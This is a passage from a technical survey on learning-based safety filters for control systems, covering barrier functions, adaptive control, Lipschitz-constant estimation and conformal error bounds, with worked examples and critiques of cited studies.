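so active sampling can reduce the number of experiments by at most a factor of about log r. For r = 21, an error of 0.1 and σ = M, the two formulas give about 6,400 and 2,100 experiments, ignoring constants. Even for a response with 1,000 coefficients, the factor is only about 7.

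The proof compares a system that doesn't respond to any input with one that responds, with a small gain τ, at one of r frequencies chosen at random. An estimator accurate to within τ/2 would have to tell them apart. The engineer doesn't know which frequency to test, so the input energy has to cover all r of them, and each gets on average only 1/r of the total. The response is hard to distinguish from noise until τ is about (σ/M)√(r/N). A resonance at an unknown frequency plays the same role as a narrow ridge at an unknown position on the floor.

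The logarithm arises because the engineer has r chances to mistake noise for a response. With more frequencies, the largest noise reading tends to be higher, so a true response must be stronger to stand out. Active sampling may avoid this by retesting the suspicious frequencies.

It isn't known whether any active method achieves the full saving in general. Tu and colleagues show that one can if the peak lies on a known list of about r frequencies and its phase is known. The engineer spends half of the experiments searching the list and the other half measuring the most promising frequency. But the peak could lie between the listed frequencies. A simple argument that handles this with a finer list needs about r/ε frequencies, and the guaranteed error then shrinks only as N^(−1/3).

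An engineer may only need to know whether the gain exceeds the limit that a controller can tolerate. Testing whether the gain is above a small threshold τ is no easier than estimating its value, because the number of experiments needed grows in the same way, as r log r/τ² for passive sampling and at least r/τ² for active sampling.

Accepting a rougher estimate doesn't give estimating the gain an advantage over identifying the model either. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, the passive formula gives about 260 experiments instead of 6,400, but these are also enough to identify the model to within 0.5. Unlike in the nonlinear case, both errors are measured on the same scale, and the gain of the estimated model differs from the true gain by no more than the gain of the model's error.

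Tu and colleagues also compared four methods in simulation. The simplest fits a model by least squares and calculates its gain. Two others use a power method, which records the output, reverses it in time and feeds it back as the next input, so the signal gradually becomes the one the system amplifies most. The fourth, weighted Thompson sampling, concentrates the input's energy on the frequencies where the gain is most likely to peak. Each test system had ten random coefficients, and each method could run 200 experiments.

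The active methods did not perform significantly better than fitting a model. Thompson sampling was about as accurate as the fitted model when the coefficients decayed over time, but did relatively worse when they didn't. The power methods stopped improving once noise dominated the signal. Tu and colleagues caution that the comparison depends on the settings, since a large number of experiments favours both the fitted model and Thompson sampling. The systems were also short, and with ten coefficients, active sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of about 2.3 at most.

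### When estimating the bound is cheaper

A rough bound on a smooth nonlinear error can take fewer samples than an accurate model. In the example with one variable, it does when the controller can tolerate a slope bound that is more than 0.28 too high but needs a model accurate to within 0.01. If a model with an error of 0.03 is good enough, five measurements provide both the model and a slope bound that is 0.5 too high. Data that identify the error also bound its slope without more measurements, as long as K is known.

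Knowing where the error is steepest helps the engineer estimate the bound with fewer samples. The force on a tyre, for example, usually changes most quickly near zero slip, while the rest of the curve depends on the road surface. A few measurements near zero can then determine L without revealing the shape of the whole curve. For a linear system whose resonance frequency is known, the engineer can put all of the input's energy at that frequency. With σ = M, this takes about 100 experiments for an accuracy of 0.1, compared with the 6,400 needed to identify all 21 coefficients. The advantage over full identification disappears if the engineer also knows the error's shape. If the error is known to be a multiple of sin(q), one exact measurement where sin(q) is not zero gives both the multiple and L.

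An engineer can also use the same bound for several tasks. Suppose a warehouse operator has trolleys on many floors, and the limit K = 4 applies to each floor on the same scale as before. Learning the error to within 0.01 takes nine measurements per floor. Estimating L to within 0.1 takes 21 measurements on one floor. If that bound holds on every floor, each new floor needs at least one more measurement as an anchor. With one anchor per new floor, using the bound takes fewer measurements from the third floor onwards, when the total is 23 compared with 27 for learning the error on all three.

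It is hard to know that the bound holds everywhere. Measurements at a few points can't rule out a ridge between them, and measurements on one floor can't rule out a steeper ramp on the next. The operator needs a reason to expect the floors to be similar, such as a building standard that limits the gradient of ramps. But the operator may be able to calculate L from such a standard without taking any measurements.

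## Can a controller be safe after learning only part of the dynamics?

Besides a single bound or a full model, a controller can learn how the machine behaves under one feedback rule, how the model error affects the barrier function, or only how the machine moved a moment ago. Each option leaves most of the dynamics unknown, so the controller needs prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. Some options guarantee only stability, meaning that the state eventually comes to rest, but it may pass through dangerous states first.

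### Stabilising a system without identifying it

Suppose a system follows x⁺ = ax + bu, and an engineer knows neither a nor b. Starting from x = 1, the engineer applies the input u = −1 and sees the state move to exactly 0.5. This shows that a − b = 0.5, but infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfy that equation. Under the feedback u = −x, the next state is (a − b)x = 0.5x. One measurement has therefore given the engineer a controller that halves the state at every step, even though a and b are still unknown.

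Here are four systems that fit the measurement. The last column gives the feedback that minimises the sum of x² + u² over all future steps.

| a | b | Growth factor under u = −x | Growth factor under u = −0.8x | Optimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | u = 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | u = −0.78x |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | u = −1.09x |
| 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | u = −1.08x |

The measurement says nothing definite about any other feedback. Under u = −0.8x, the last system grows by 50% per step.

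Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2020) generalise this example in *Data Informativity*. They call data informative for stabilisation if one feedback stabilises every system that could have produced the data. Take a linear system with n states, m inputs and no noise. Put the measured states in the columns of a matrix X, the inputs in U and the next states in X⁺. Identifying the system requires the stacked matrix of X and U to have rank n + m, which takes at least n + m samples. Stabilising it requires only that X has rank n and that some matrix R satisfies

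XR = I, with all eigenvalues of X⁺R smaller than 1 in size.

The controller is then u = URx. The true system satisfies X⁺ = AX + BU, and multiplying by R gives X⁺R = A + BUR, the matrix that governs the system under this feedback. The engineer can therefore calculate this matrix from the data without knowing A or B.

With 20 states and ten inputs, identification takes at least 30 samples and stabilisation at least 20. But 20 samples are enough only if the inputs applied happen to match a feedback that stabilises the system. With exactly n independent states, R is unique, so the engineer can certify only the feedback that matches those inputs. If the state in the scalar example had moved to 1.2 instead of 0.5, the measurement would have shown that u = −x fails, but not which feedback works.

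In *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing Linear Dynamical Systems from Data*, Werner and Peherstorfer (2022) prove that if feedback can stabilise a system of dimension n, there are n states from which an engineer can construct a stabilising controller, regardless of the number of inputs. They demonstrate this by stabilising a simulated flow behind a cylinder with less data than identifying a model would require. Finding suitable inputs before knowing the system remains difficult.

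Van Waarde and colleagues find that if the controller must also be optimal, the data must identify the system, except in a trivial case where the best input is always zero. The table shows why, since the four systems share a stabilising feedback but have different optimal ones.

These results concern stability. Suppose the data show that the closed-loop matrix is

[0.5 2; 0 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the system is stable, but it moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) in one step. That would be unsafe if the first state had to stay below 1. The engineer can fix this with the same ellipsoid check as in the Lipschitz design, because the closed-loop matrix is known. A safety filter is harder to build, because it has to predict the effect of inputs other than the certified feedback.

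The engineer knows beforehand that the system is linear and the measurements are exact. The measurements don't have to be exact if the noise has a known limit and the signal is large enough. If the reading of 0.5 may be wrong by 0.1, the growth factor lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the engineer had started at x = 0.1 with an input of −0.1, the same noise would allow factors from −0.5 to 1.5, and the test would be useless. The first measurement also has no safety guarantee, because the engineer takes it before knowing how the system responds.

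### Learning only the error that affects the barrier

A safety filter uses the dynamics only to calculate how fast the barrier function h changes. Taylor and colleagues therefore learn only the error in that calculation. The true rate is

dh/dt = nominal rate + c₀(x) + c₁(x)u₁ + … + cₘ(x)uₘ,

where c₀ is the error that doesn't depend on the input and each other term corrects the effect of one input. This makes m + 1 unknown functions, whereas the full model error has n(m + 1). For a drone with 12 states and four inputs, the numbers are 5 and 60. If h is the distance to a wall and its rate of change is the drone's speed towards the wall, an unmodelled sideways drift parallel to the wall doesn't affect the calculation, so the method doesn't need to learn it.

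However, learning five functions instead of 60 doesn't cut the number of samples by a factor of 12, because each measurement of the drone's motion gives all 12 rates of change at once. Each of the five functions can also still depend on all 12 states, and the number of samples needed to learn a general Lipschitz function grows exponentially with the number of states. The method saves many samples only if the error in dh/dt is simpler than the full error, for example because it depends on fewer states. The learned functions are also specific to one barrier, so a new obstacle requires new functions, while a full model of the error would work for any obstacle.

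Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the controller's model. A filter using the old model let the vehicle tip beyond its limit. They then ran ten experiments from different starting states, retraining two neural networks after each one on all the data collected so far. They gradually increased the learned correction's influence on the controller, because a new controller can take the vehicle to states where the networks have no data. After the ten experiments, the vehicle stayed within the limit.

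They also tested a real Segway with a limit on how fast it could tip. They trained the correction on three runs with the uncorrected filter, and the corrected filter then kept the vehicle within the limit. This is encouraging, but the uncorrected filter broke the limit on the same speed profile, so the training data came from unsafe behaviour. The method also assumes that a barrier function that works for the nominal model works for the real machine. This is reasonable if the motors can still act on the machine as the model assumes, but it doesn't bound the neural networks' error.

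### What happens if the learned correction is imperfect?

A follow-up by Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, relates the remaining error to how far the system can leave the safe set. Suppose the corrected prediction of dh/dt is never wrong by more than e. The filter makes the predicted rate at least −αh, so the true rate satisfies

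dh/dt ≥ −αh − e.

When h falls to −e/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall further. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays in the slightly larger set h ≥ −e/α. This property is called projection-to-state safety because it depends only on the part of the model error that affects h.

For the trolley with α = 1 per second, an unlearned slope of 0.5 metres per second could carry it half a metre past the limit. If learning reduces the error to 0.1 metres per second, the overshoot is at most 10 centimetres. The engineer can then keep the trolley away from the wall by moving the limit back 10 centimetres.

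This still requires a bound on the remaining error e at every state the machine might visit. In experiments on a simulated and a real Segway, Taylor and colleagues calculated e after each run from the largest error along that run. The simulation included sensor noise and input delay, and its barrier function had no explicit formula, so the controller had to calculate it by simulating a backup manoeuvre. Learning reduced the error and raised the guaranteed minimum of h on both Segways. But an error measured on one run doesn't limit the error on the next, and they leave methods for bounding the worst case to future work.

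### Adaptive barrier functions

Adaptive control usually assumes a system of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u,

where F contains known functions and θ contains their unknown, constant coefficients. Estimating θ accurately requires persistent excitation, but an adaptive barrier function can guarantee safety even if the estimate never becomes accurate.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, adjusts the estimate according to both the observed motion and the distance to danger. Suppose the floor adds an unknown constant speed θ to the trolley, with an estimate θ̂. The filter treats the estimate as correct and requires u + θ̂ ≤ αh. Leaving out a term that helps the trolley reach its target, the estimate changes according to

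dθ̂/dt = Γ[1/(h(1 + h)) + γ(θ − θ̂)],

where Γ and γ are positive constants. The controller obtains θ − θ̂ by comparing the measured and predicted speeds, so it doesn't need to know θ itself. The other term raises the estimate of the push towards the wall whatever the measurements show. With Γ = 1, this term is 0.5 at one metre from the wall and about 9 at ten centimetres. The filter therefore becomes more cautious as the trolley gets closer.

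To prove safety, define

E = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2Γ).

E becomes infinite as the trolley reaches the wall. The unknown error θ̂ − θ adds two terms to E's rate of change, one because the filter used the wrong estimate and one because the estimate is changing. These terms cancel. The correction from the measured speed can only reduce E, so E grows by at most α per second. This keeps E finite over any finite time, and the trolley therefore can't reach the wall.

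A bad initial estimate still lets the trolley get closer. The guaranteed value of h/(1 + h) is its value for a correct initial estimate multiplied by exp(−(θ̂(0) − θ)²/(2Γ)). If the initial error is 1, this factor is 0.61 for Γ = 1 and 0.007 for Γ = 0.1.

The guarantee holds only if the coefficients are constant, their size has a known limit, and the input can change dh/dt directly. The speed measurement can be noisy as long as the noise is bounded. The proof doesn't account for limits on the input. It also assumes continuous time, which matters because the estimate can change extremely fast near the edge. With Γ = 1 and one centimetre from the edge, a controller that updates 50 times a second would change its estimate by about 2 metres per second in a single step.

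The safety proof doesn't depend on persistent excitation, but excitation improves performance. When the measurements are exact, it makes the estimate converge to the true coefficients. In Kamaldar's analysis, this tightens the bound on how much the controller must relax its goal of reaching the target, so the system behaves more like one with an exact model.

### How much adaptation improves on a fixed margin

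Kamaldar tested the method in a simulated cruise-control task. A car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car, and three coefficients for rolling resistance and air drag were unknown. The lead car drove at nearly constant speeds, so the coefficient estimates didn't converge, but the following car remained safe. The adaptive filter kept the car an average of 0.53 metres beyond the required gap, compared with 6.27 metres for a filter with a fixed worst-case margin.

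The fixed filter's assumptions explain much of this difference. It limited only the overall size of the three coefficients, so it also guarded against negative drag, which would push the car forwards. At a steady 10 metres per second, these assumptions give a margin of 2.81 metres, which matches the smallest margin in the simulation. Assuming only that drag can't be negative would reduce this to 0.62 metres. The average over the lead car's four speeds would be about 1.3 metres, ignoring the periods when the speed changes. Ruling out negative drag would therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of adaptation without any data.

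In another simulation, a robot had to drive around an obstacle in an unknown drift. Its curved path varied enough for the estimate to converge, and it arrived in 7.42 seconds with the adaptive filter, compared with 8.40 with the fixed one. A simulated drone also had to fly through a 0.4-metre gap in an unknown crosswind. The fixed filter couldn't find a solution, but the drone got through with the adaptive filter.

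Kamaldar also proves that the adaptive filter always permits every input that the fixed one permits. If the estimate is wrong, though, an input that only the adaptive filter permits may violate the true barrier condition at that moment, and safety then depends on the estimate changing quickly enough.

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) works directly in discrete time and allows bounded disturbances. Its safety filter can use any estimation method that provides a best guess of the coefficients and a set certain to contain the true ones. There must also be a limit on how much the guess can change in one step, and one always exists because the initial set is bounded.

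The method shrinks the safe set according to the estimation error. If one coefficient has an error of e_θ, the barrier value must be at least e_θ²/(2Γ). With Γ = 1, this minimum is 0.08 when the coefficient is known to within 0.4, and 0.005 when it is known to within 0.1. More data can therefore enlarge the usable region, but the controller doesn't need the exact coefficient.

### Using only the most recent motion

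Ray and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the drift f and don't try to learn it as a function. Their method uses the most recent motion as well as the current state. The state alone can't guarantee safety, because at the edge of the safe set, whatever input the controller chooses, some possible drift would push the state out.

Suppose the trolley is moving towards the wall at 1.3 metres per second with an input of 1. The controller has to make it move away at 0.1 metres per second or more, so the velocity has to change by at least 1.4. If the controller has learned that one unit of input changes the velocity by between 0.5 and 2, reducing the input by 2.8 is always enough, however much of the 1.3 came from the floor.

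Knowing the input's effect only roughly makes the correction less precise. With the new input of −1.8, the trolley could move backwards at anywhere from 0.1 to 4.3 metres per second. A real motor may be unable to deliver such a correction, and a faster reversal may itself be dangerous.

The method uses the system's previous state, current state and last input, however many state variables it has. But the engineer must know the directions in which the inputs push the state, and the strength of each push to within known factors. The proof also requires that the inputs can push the state in every direction, so there must be at least as many inputs as state variables.

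This last assumption rules out most vehicles, including the examples Ray and colleagues use. Their bicycle model has two states and one input, and the vehicle in their learning test has four states and one input. The method may still work when the input directly affects dh/dt, as in the trolley example, but the published theorem doesn't cover these vehicles.

The theorem does apply to the one-dimensional test. The system started at 0.1999 and had to stay below 0.2, and under its existing controller it would have crossed that limit in about a millisecond. The method kept it safe from the start, while five other adaptive and learning-based methods needed more data before they behaved safely.

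In the vehicle test, a reinforcement learning agent had to learn to make a right turn. Ray and colleagues report no safety violations with their method, and the agent learned about as fast as one without protection. But it is unclear how they counted violations, because the barrier function they list is far below zero at the vehicle's starting state, which would make the vehicle unsafe from the beginning.

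The controller may also switch too often. It corrects the input only when h reaches a chosen threshold, then returns control to the existing controller once h rises above it. If the existing controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge, control would alternate between the correction and the existing controller infinitely fast in continuous time, which would violate the proof's assumption of finitely many jumps in any finite interval. A digital controller would instead switch at its sampling rate.

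Ray and colleagues leave discrete time and random disturbances to future work. Sensor noise also matters, because the method needs the velocity. If position readings taken 10 milliseconds apart can each be wrong by a millimetre, the velocity calculated from them can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second. Waiting longer between readings reduces this error but gives the drift more time to change.

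## What happens to the safety guarantee when the bound is itself learned?

A safety filter uses data to compute a bound, the bound to set a margin, and the margin to limit the input, so if the bound is too low, the margin and the input limit are wrong too. In the earlier example with one measurement at x = 0.5, a filter that uses L = 2 permits u = −0.4 at x = 0.7. If the true constant is 3, the error there could be 0.9, and the system could move forward at 0.5 although the barrier condition allows only 0.3. If the system stays within 0.2 of a measurement, the filter's bound is too low by at most 0.2, and the result of Taylor and colleagues on imperfect corrections limits the overshoot to 0.2.

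Overestimating L only reduces performance. A filter that uses L = 3 when the true value is 2 permits only u = −0.6, so the system stops earlier than it needs to. An engineer who learns L should therefore err on the high side, and needs to know how likely the estimate is to be at least the true value.

### Extrapolating from the steepest slopes

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) fit a neural network to a machine's dynamics. To bound the remaining error, they estimate L with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, calculate the slope of the error between the points in each pair, and keep the largest slope. Repeating this gives many maxima, none of which exceeds L if the data are exact.

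A classical theorem says that the maxima of very large batches can follow only three types of distribution. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has an upper limit γ. The probability that a maximum is below w is then

exp(−((γ − w)/a)^b) for w below γ,

where a and b set the width and shape of the curve. If the slopes follow this distribution, γ is the Lipschitz constant. Knuth and colleagues fit the curve to the maxima and check it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. If the fit passes, they add a margin based on its standard error, chosen so that the result exceeds L with a stated probability ρ. For their simulated quadrotor, the fitted limit was 0.205 and the margin for ρ = 97.5% was 0.011.

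The estimate then determines where the planner may trust the network. At a new point, the network's error is at most L times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the error at that training point. Over a whole region, this gives

ε = Lb + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and e is the largest training error. The trusted region consists of all states and inputs within a radius r of a training point, after a filtering step that drops points where the network fits badly. The planner needs r to be larger than ε, so that a prediction that is off by ε still leaves the machine inside the region. This is possible only if L is below 1, and then any r above e/(1 − L) works. With e = 0.1, the radius must exceed 0.125 for L = 0.2 and 1 for L = 0.9.

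The controller corrects for each error at the next step, so the errors don't add up along the path. It picks the input that, according to the network, would take the machine from its actual state to the next planned state. The machine then lands within ε of that state, wherever it started. This correction requires at least as many inputs as states, which rules out most vehicles.

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. The quadrotor was an idealised one with six states and six inputs.

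| System | Points for the network | Points for estimating L | Guaranteed tracking error | Worst observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

The quadrotor avoided every obstacle on 500 planned paths, and the arm did so on 20. A planner that used the same kind of network but ignored the trusted region had an average worst error of 8.7 in the two-state example and 10.6 on the quadrotor, so staying near the data clearly matters. The tests provide less evidence about how accurate the estimate of L has to be, because the quadrotor used less than a tenth of its margin, although the arm with obstacles used 96% of its own.

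### What the probability rests on

The planner needs three Lipschitz constants, one for the network's error and two for parts of the network itself. If each estimate has a 97.5% chance of being high enough, the chance that all three are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. An engineer could in principle calculate the two constants for parts of the network from its weights alone, but the tools that Knuth and colleagues considered were too slow or gave bounds that were too loose for networks of this size.

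The probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. How much this matters depends on how close the observed slopes come to L. Suppose the error rises at a constant rate in one direction and depends on 12 variables, the number of states and inputs of the quadrotor. In 12 dimensions, most lines between random points are close to perpendicular to the direction of steepest change, and only about one pair in 1,000 gives a slope above 80% of L. The maxima of batches of 1,000 pairs therefore cluster around 80% of L, and the fitted curve has to extrapolate the remaining 20%. This is the easiest possible case, since the error is equally steep everywhere.

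The test of fit offers limited protection because it can reject a bad fit but can't confirm a good one. Knuth and colleagues also apply it to the same maxima they used for fitting, which makes the test easier to pass. The batches have to be independent too, but the 275 points in one of the arm experiments form only 137 pairs with no point in common, so large batches would have to reuse points.

Extreme value theory can also miss a steep region. Suppose a ten-metre floor slopes gently except at the two-centimetre ridge from the earlier trolley example, where L is 10 per second. Among 1,000 random pairs, the chance that any shows at least half the true slope is below 2%. The maxima then mostly reflect the gentle part of the floor, and a fit to them can pass the test and give a narrow confidence margin. Knuth and colleagues' estimator is a reasonable way to choose a safety factor, but I would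 not read its 97.5% as a measured success rate.

### Bounding the prediction error directly

Conformal prediction bounds a model's error without estimating a slope. The engineer trains a model of d on some of the data and records how wrong it is on the rest, called the calibration data. With 99 recorded errors, the 90th smallest is a 90% bound on the next one. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90.

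Conformal prediction works for any model, but only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from a flying drone are not exchangeable, because successive errors resemble each other and the wind changes. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives recent errors more weight. A neural network learns d during flight, and a safety filter adds the conformal bound to the network's prediction.

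Weighting recent errors more heavily reduces the effect of changing conditions but doesn't remove it, so the true coverage can still fall below the stated level. Discounting old errors quickly also limits how high the confidence level can be. If each error counts 10% less than the one after it, the past errors never carry enough total weight to give a finite bound at 90% confidence or above.

Another problem is that sensors measure the drone's state, not d. Pan and colleagues offer two solutions. One estimates d from the change between successive states, which is only an approximation. The other starts from a conformal bound q on the error in the predicted state and proves that, with the stated probability,

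‖d̂ − d‖ ≤ L/2 + (L_h + 2)q.

Here d̂ is the network's estimate and L_h is its Lipschitz constant. L is now a limit on how fast the mismatch between the learned and true errors can change over time. It combines the Lipschitz constants of both functions with limits on the speed of the actual and predicted states.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the mismatch is 1 now and changes by at most L = 0.4 per second. After a second it is still at least 0.6, so it averages at least 0.8, and the predicted state drifts from the true one by at least 0.8. If the predictions are within q of the true state at both ends of the second, the drift is at most 2q. The mismatch therefore can't exceed 2q + L/2. The remaining term, L_h·q, accounts for evaluating the network at the predicted state instead of the true one.

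The conformal method therefore still needs a rate bound, including a Lipschitz constant for the unknown error. The L/2 term remains even when every prediction is perfect, because the proof uses a one-second window. With a window of T seconds, the same argument gives LT/2 + 2q/T, whose minimum over T is 2√(Lq). For L = 1 and q = 0.01, using the best T would reduce the sum of the two terms from 0.52 to 0.2.

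### Neural Barriers in simulation and in the wind

In simulation, Pan and colleagues made a point mass follow a circle that passed through a forbidden sphere, while an unknown force alternately pushed it towards and away from the centre. They then flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in a fan-driven wind of 7.6 metres per second. The table shows, for each filter, the time spent in the unsafe set and the average distance from the obstacles.

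| Filter | Unsafe time, simulation | Distance, simulation | Unsafe time, quadrotor | Distance, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | 0% | 1.59 m | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, fixed form of error | 43–47% | 0.11–0.33 m | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, approximate bound | 0% | 0.16–0.36 m | 0.38–1.43% | 0.12–0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, proven bound | 0% | about 2.6 m | not flown | not flown |

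The proven bound kept the point mass further from obstacles than the worst-case filter did. The quadrotor flew with the approximate bound, so its good results don't test the theorem. With that bound, the quadrotor stayed closer to the obstacles than with the worst-case filter but spent more time in the unsafe set. The adaptive filters did much worse, probably because they assumed a simple form for the wind's effect.

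The simulations used a coverage target of only 60%, because a higher target made the controller too cautious at the start. With the approximate bound, the online version covered the true error 57–67% of the time. It still avoided every violation, which shows how much slack the rest of the filter provided. A wrong bound causes a violation only if the machine is near an obstacle and the error pushes it toward that obstacle.

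### Bounding the norm of the error function

Gaussian processes and related methods build their estimates from a kernel, a function that states how similar the error should be at two points. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive error bounds of the form

Bσ(x) + noise term.

Here σ(x) plays the role of a Gaussian process's standard deviation, and B limits the error function's norm, the measure of complexity that Koller and colleagues also bound. The bound holds with the stated probability at all states and times simultaneously, as a safety filter requires.

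B plays the same role as L, because underestimating it makes the first term too small everywhere. Bounding the norm is also a stronger assumption than bounding the Lipschitz constant. For the common squared-exponential kernel with unit height and length scale ℓ, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, but a Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a finite norm. Exact data give only a lower bound on the norm, as they do for L. B is also harder to set from engineering knowledge, since an engineer can look up the steepest permitted ramp in a warehouse, but few could state the norm of the function that describes its floor.

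Assumptions about the noise matter too. Suppose the method covers the range of states with 1,000 grid cells and the engineer wants 95% confidence. By Teutsch and colleagues' formulas, the factor that multiplies the noise is about 5 if the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but 200 if the engineer knows only the variance.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a deterministic bound on a network's error by assuming that the Lipschitz constants are known. The bound grows with the distance to the nearest training point. In a simulated task with several robots, it reduced the collision rate to 1.1%, from 1.8% with their previous method. The bound can fail only if the assumed constants are wrong.

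### Data from the wrong places

A learned model can fail in the same places as a learned bound L. If the data miss the steepest part of the error, the estimate of L is too low there, and the model's prediction is probably wrong too. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because its ranking applies only to states like those in the calibration data.

Learning can also take the machine outside its training data, because smaller margins let the controller go closer to obstacles than it did when it collected the measurements. Pan and colleagues pre-trained one version of their network on a 150-second flight with the cautious worst-case filter. With that version, the machine flew at an average distance of 0.14 metres and was unsafe 0.41% of the time. After further training on a flight with the new controller, the distance fell to 0.12 metres and the unsafe time rose to 1.38%. Flying closer may explain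 the increase, but five trials per version are too few to be sure.

The trusted region of Knuth and colleagues is a direct remedy because the planner never uses the network far from its training points. However, this means the machine can't go anywhere new without more data.

### Safe at each step or for the whole journey

A bound that holds with 90% probability at each step is a weak guarantee for a controller that acts 100 times a second, because it allows an average of ten wrong bounds every second. Even if each step had an independent 1% chance of a wrong bound, only about 37% of 100-step runs would have none.

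The standard fix is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 99% confidence over 100 steps, each step needs a 99.99% bound. Errors at different steps can have different distributions, so each step needs its own calibration errors. Each recorded journey supplies one error per step, so a 99.99% bound needs at least 9,999 journeys.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each journey a single score, the largest of its errors after weighting each step. The weights come from separate data and keep steps with large errors from widening the bounds on the other steps. The method ranks whole journeys by score and needs only 99 of them for a 99% bound. It does not assume that the dynamics are smooth. The new journey must still come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a different controller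 or set of starting states would require new calibration data.

Knuth and colleagues' 93% is a different kind of probability because it applies only once, to the estimates of the constants. If the estimates are high enough, every plan is safe as long as the dynamics stay the same, however long the machine runs. If they are too low, the guarantee doesn't hold for any plan on any machine that uses them.

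### When the machine changes after the data

Knuth and colleagues assume fixed dynamics without noise, so wear or a new payload can invalidate both the network and the estimate of L. Some changes make the model wrong but leave L valid. For example, a constant extra push shifts d by the same amount everywhere, so a filter that had a valid L can keep it and needs only a new measurement as its anchor.

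Pan and colleagues retrain their network about twice a second and update the calibration ten times a second, using up to 120 recent errors from about one second of flight. This adapts quickly, but the filter has to record larger errors before it can allow for them. If all errors are weighted equally, a 90% bound starts to reflect a change only after 12 large errors, which takes 0.1 seconds. Giving recent errors more weight shortens the delay. An abrupt change still leaves a brief gap in the guarantee, as it does with a disturbance observer.

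### When no input is certifiably safe

Even a correct bound can leave the filter with no input that satisfies the barrier condition under the worst-case model error. Many methods assume a safe backup controller exists for this situation. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) collect more data instead.

Their method uses a Gaussian process to calculate a lower and an upper limit on dh/dt for each input. It normally requires the lower limit to satisfy the barrier condition with a margin. When no input does, it applies the one with the highest upper limit, measures the result and updates the model. Suppose dh/dt must be at least −0.3. Stopping the trolley would give a rate between −1.2 and 0.1, and full reverse would give between −0.8 and 1.4. Neither is certain to be safe, so the method tries full reverse, which has the higher upper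 limit. If the measured rate is 0.9, the filter has found a safe input. If it is −0.7, reverse fails the condition, and the filter can use the measurement to choose another input. Bandit algorithms, which choose among slot machines with unknown payouts, use the same rule.

The method must finish exploring before the system reaches the edge. Capone and colleagues assume that some input always beats the barrier condition by at least ε, and prove that a limited number of measurements, N, is then enough to make the filter usable again with high probability. The total exploration time, N times the sampling interval, must be less than

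ε / (α × L_h × v),

where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and v is the system's top speed. (The published theorem prints the inequality the other way round, but the text asks for a high sampling rate.) For a trolley with α = 1 per second, L_h = 1, a top speed of 2.5 metres per second and ε = 0.1 metres per second, this leaves 0.04 seconds. If N is 100, the controller has to measure 2,500 times a second.

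In simulation, the method kept a car and a quadrotor safe although it started without a model of how the inputs act. It used ten earlier data points only to set the kernel's parameters. At first the filter often had no certified input, but this stopped after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor. Both runs took a measurement every ten microseconds. At lower sampling rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than a method that explored with random inputs. The quadrotor could also command a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, which in metres per second squared would be more than 1,500 times gravity.

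As Capone and colleagues say, their method provides safety without a prior model, but the guarantee still requires the engineer to know the top speed, a limit on the noise and a bound B on the norm of the dynamics.

### Certifying a barrier function by sampling

So far, the barrier function h has been given. If an engineer learns h as well, for example as a neural network, they also have to check that it satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the safe set. One way is to test a finite number of states and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states between them, as Strong and colleagues do with their mesh.

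*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of tests by sampling less densely away from the edge of the set. Deep inside the set, h can fall a long way in one step without becoming negative, so each test covers a larger area. In the paper's two-state example, the allowed distance to the nearest test point is about 0.004 near the edge and 0.2 at the deepest point. Dividing the set into 11 layers cut the number of samples from about 2.1 million to 112,000.

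The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. If N randomly chosen states all pass, then with 95% confidence at most a fraction 8.6/(N − 1) of the set fails. But in many dimensions, even a wide failing region can take up a small fraction of the set. In a set shaped like a ball of radius 1, a failing ball of radius 0.1 takes up 1% of the volume in two dimensions and a millionth in six. Ruling it out takes about 860 samples in two dimensions, 8.6 million in six and 8.6 trillion in 12.

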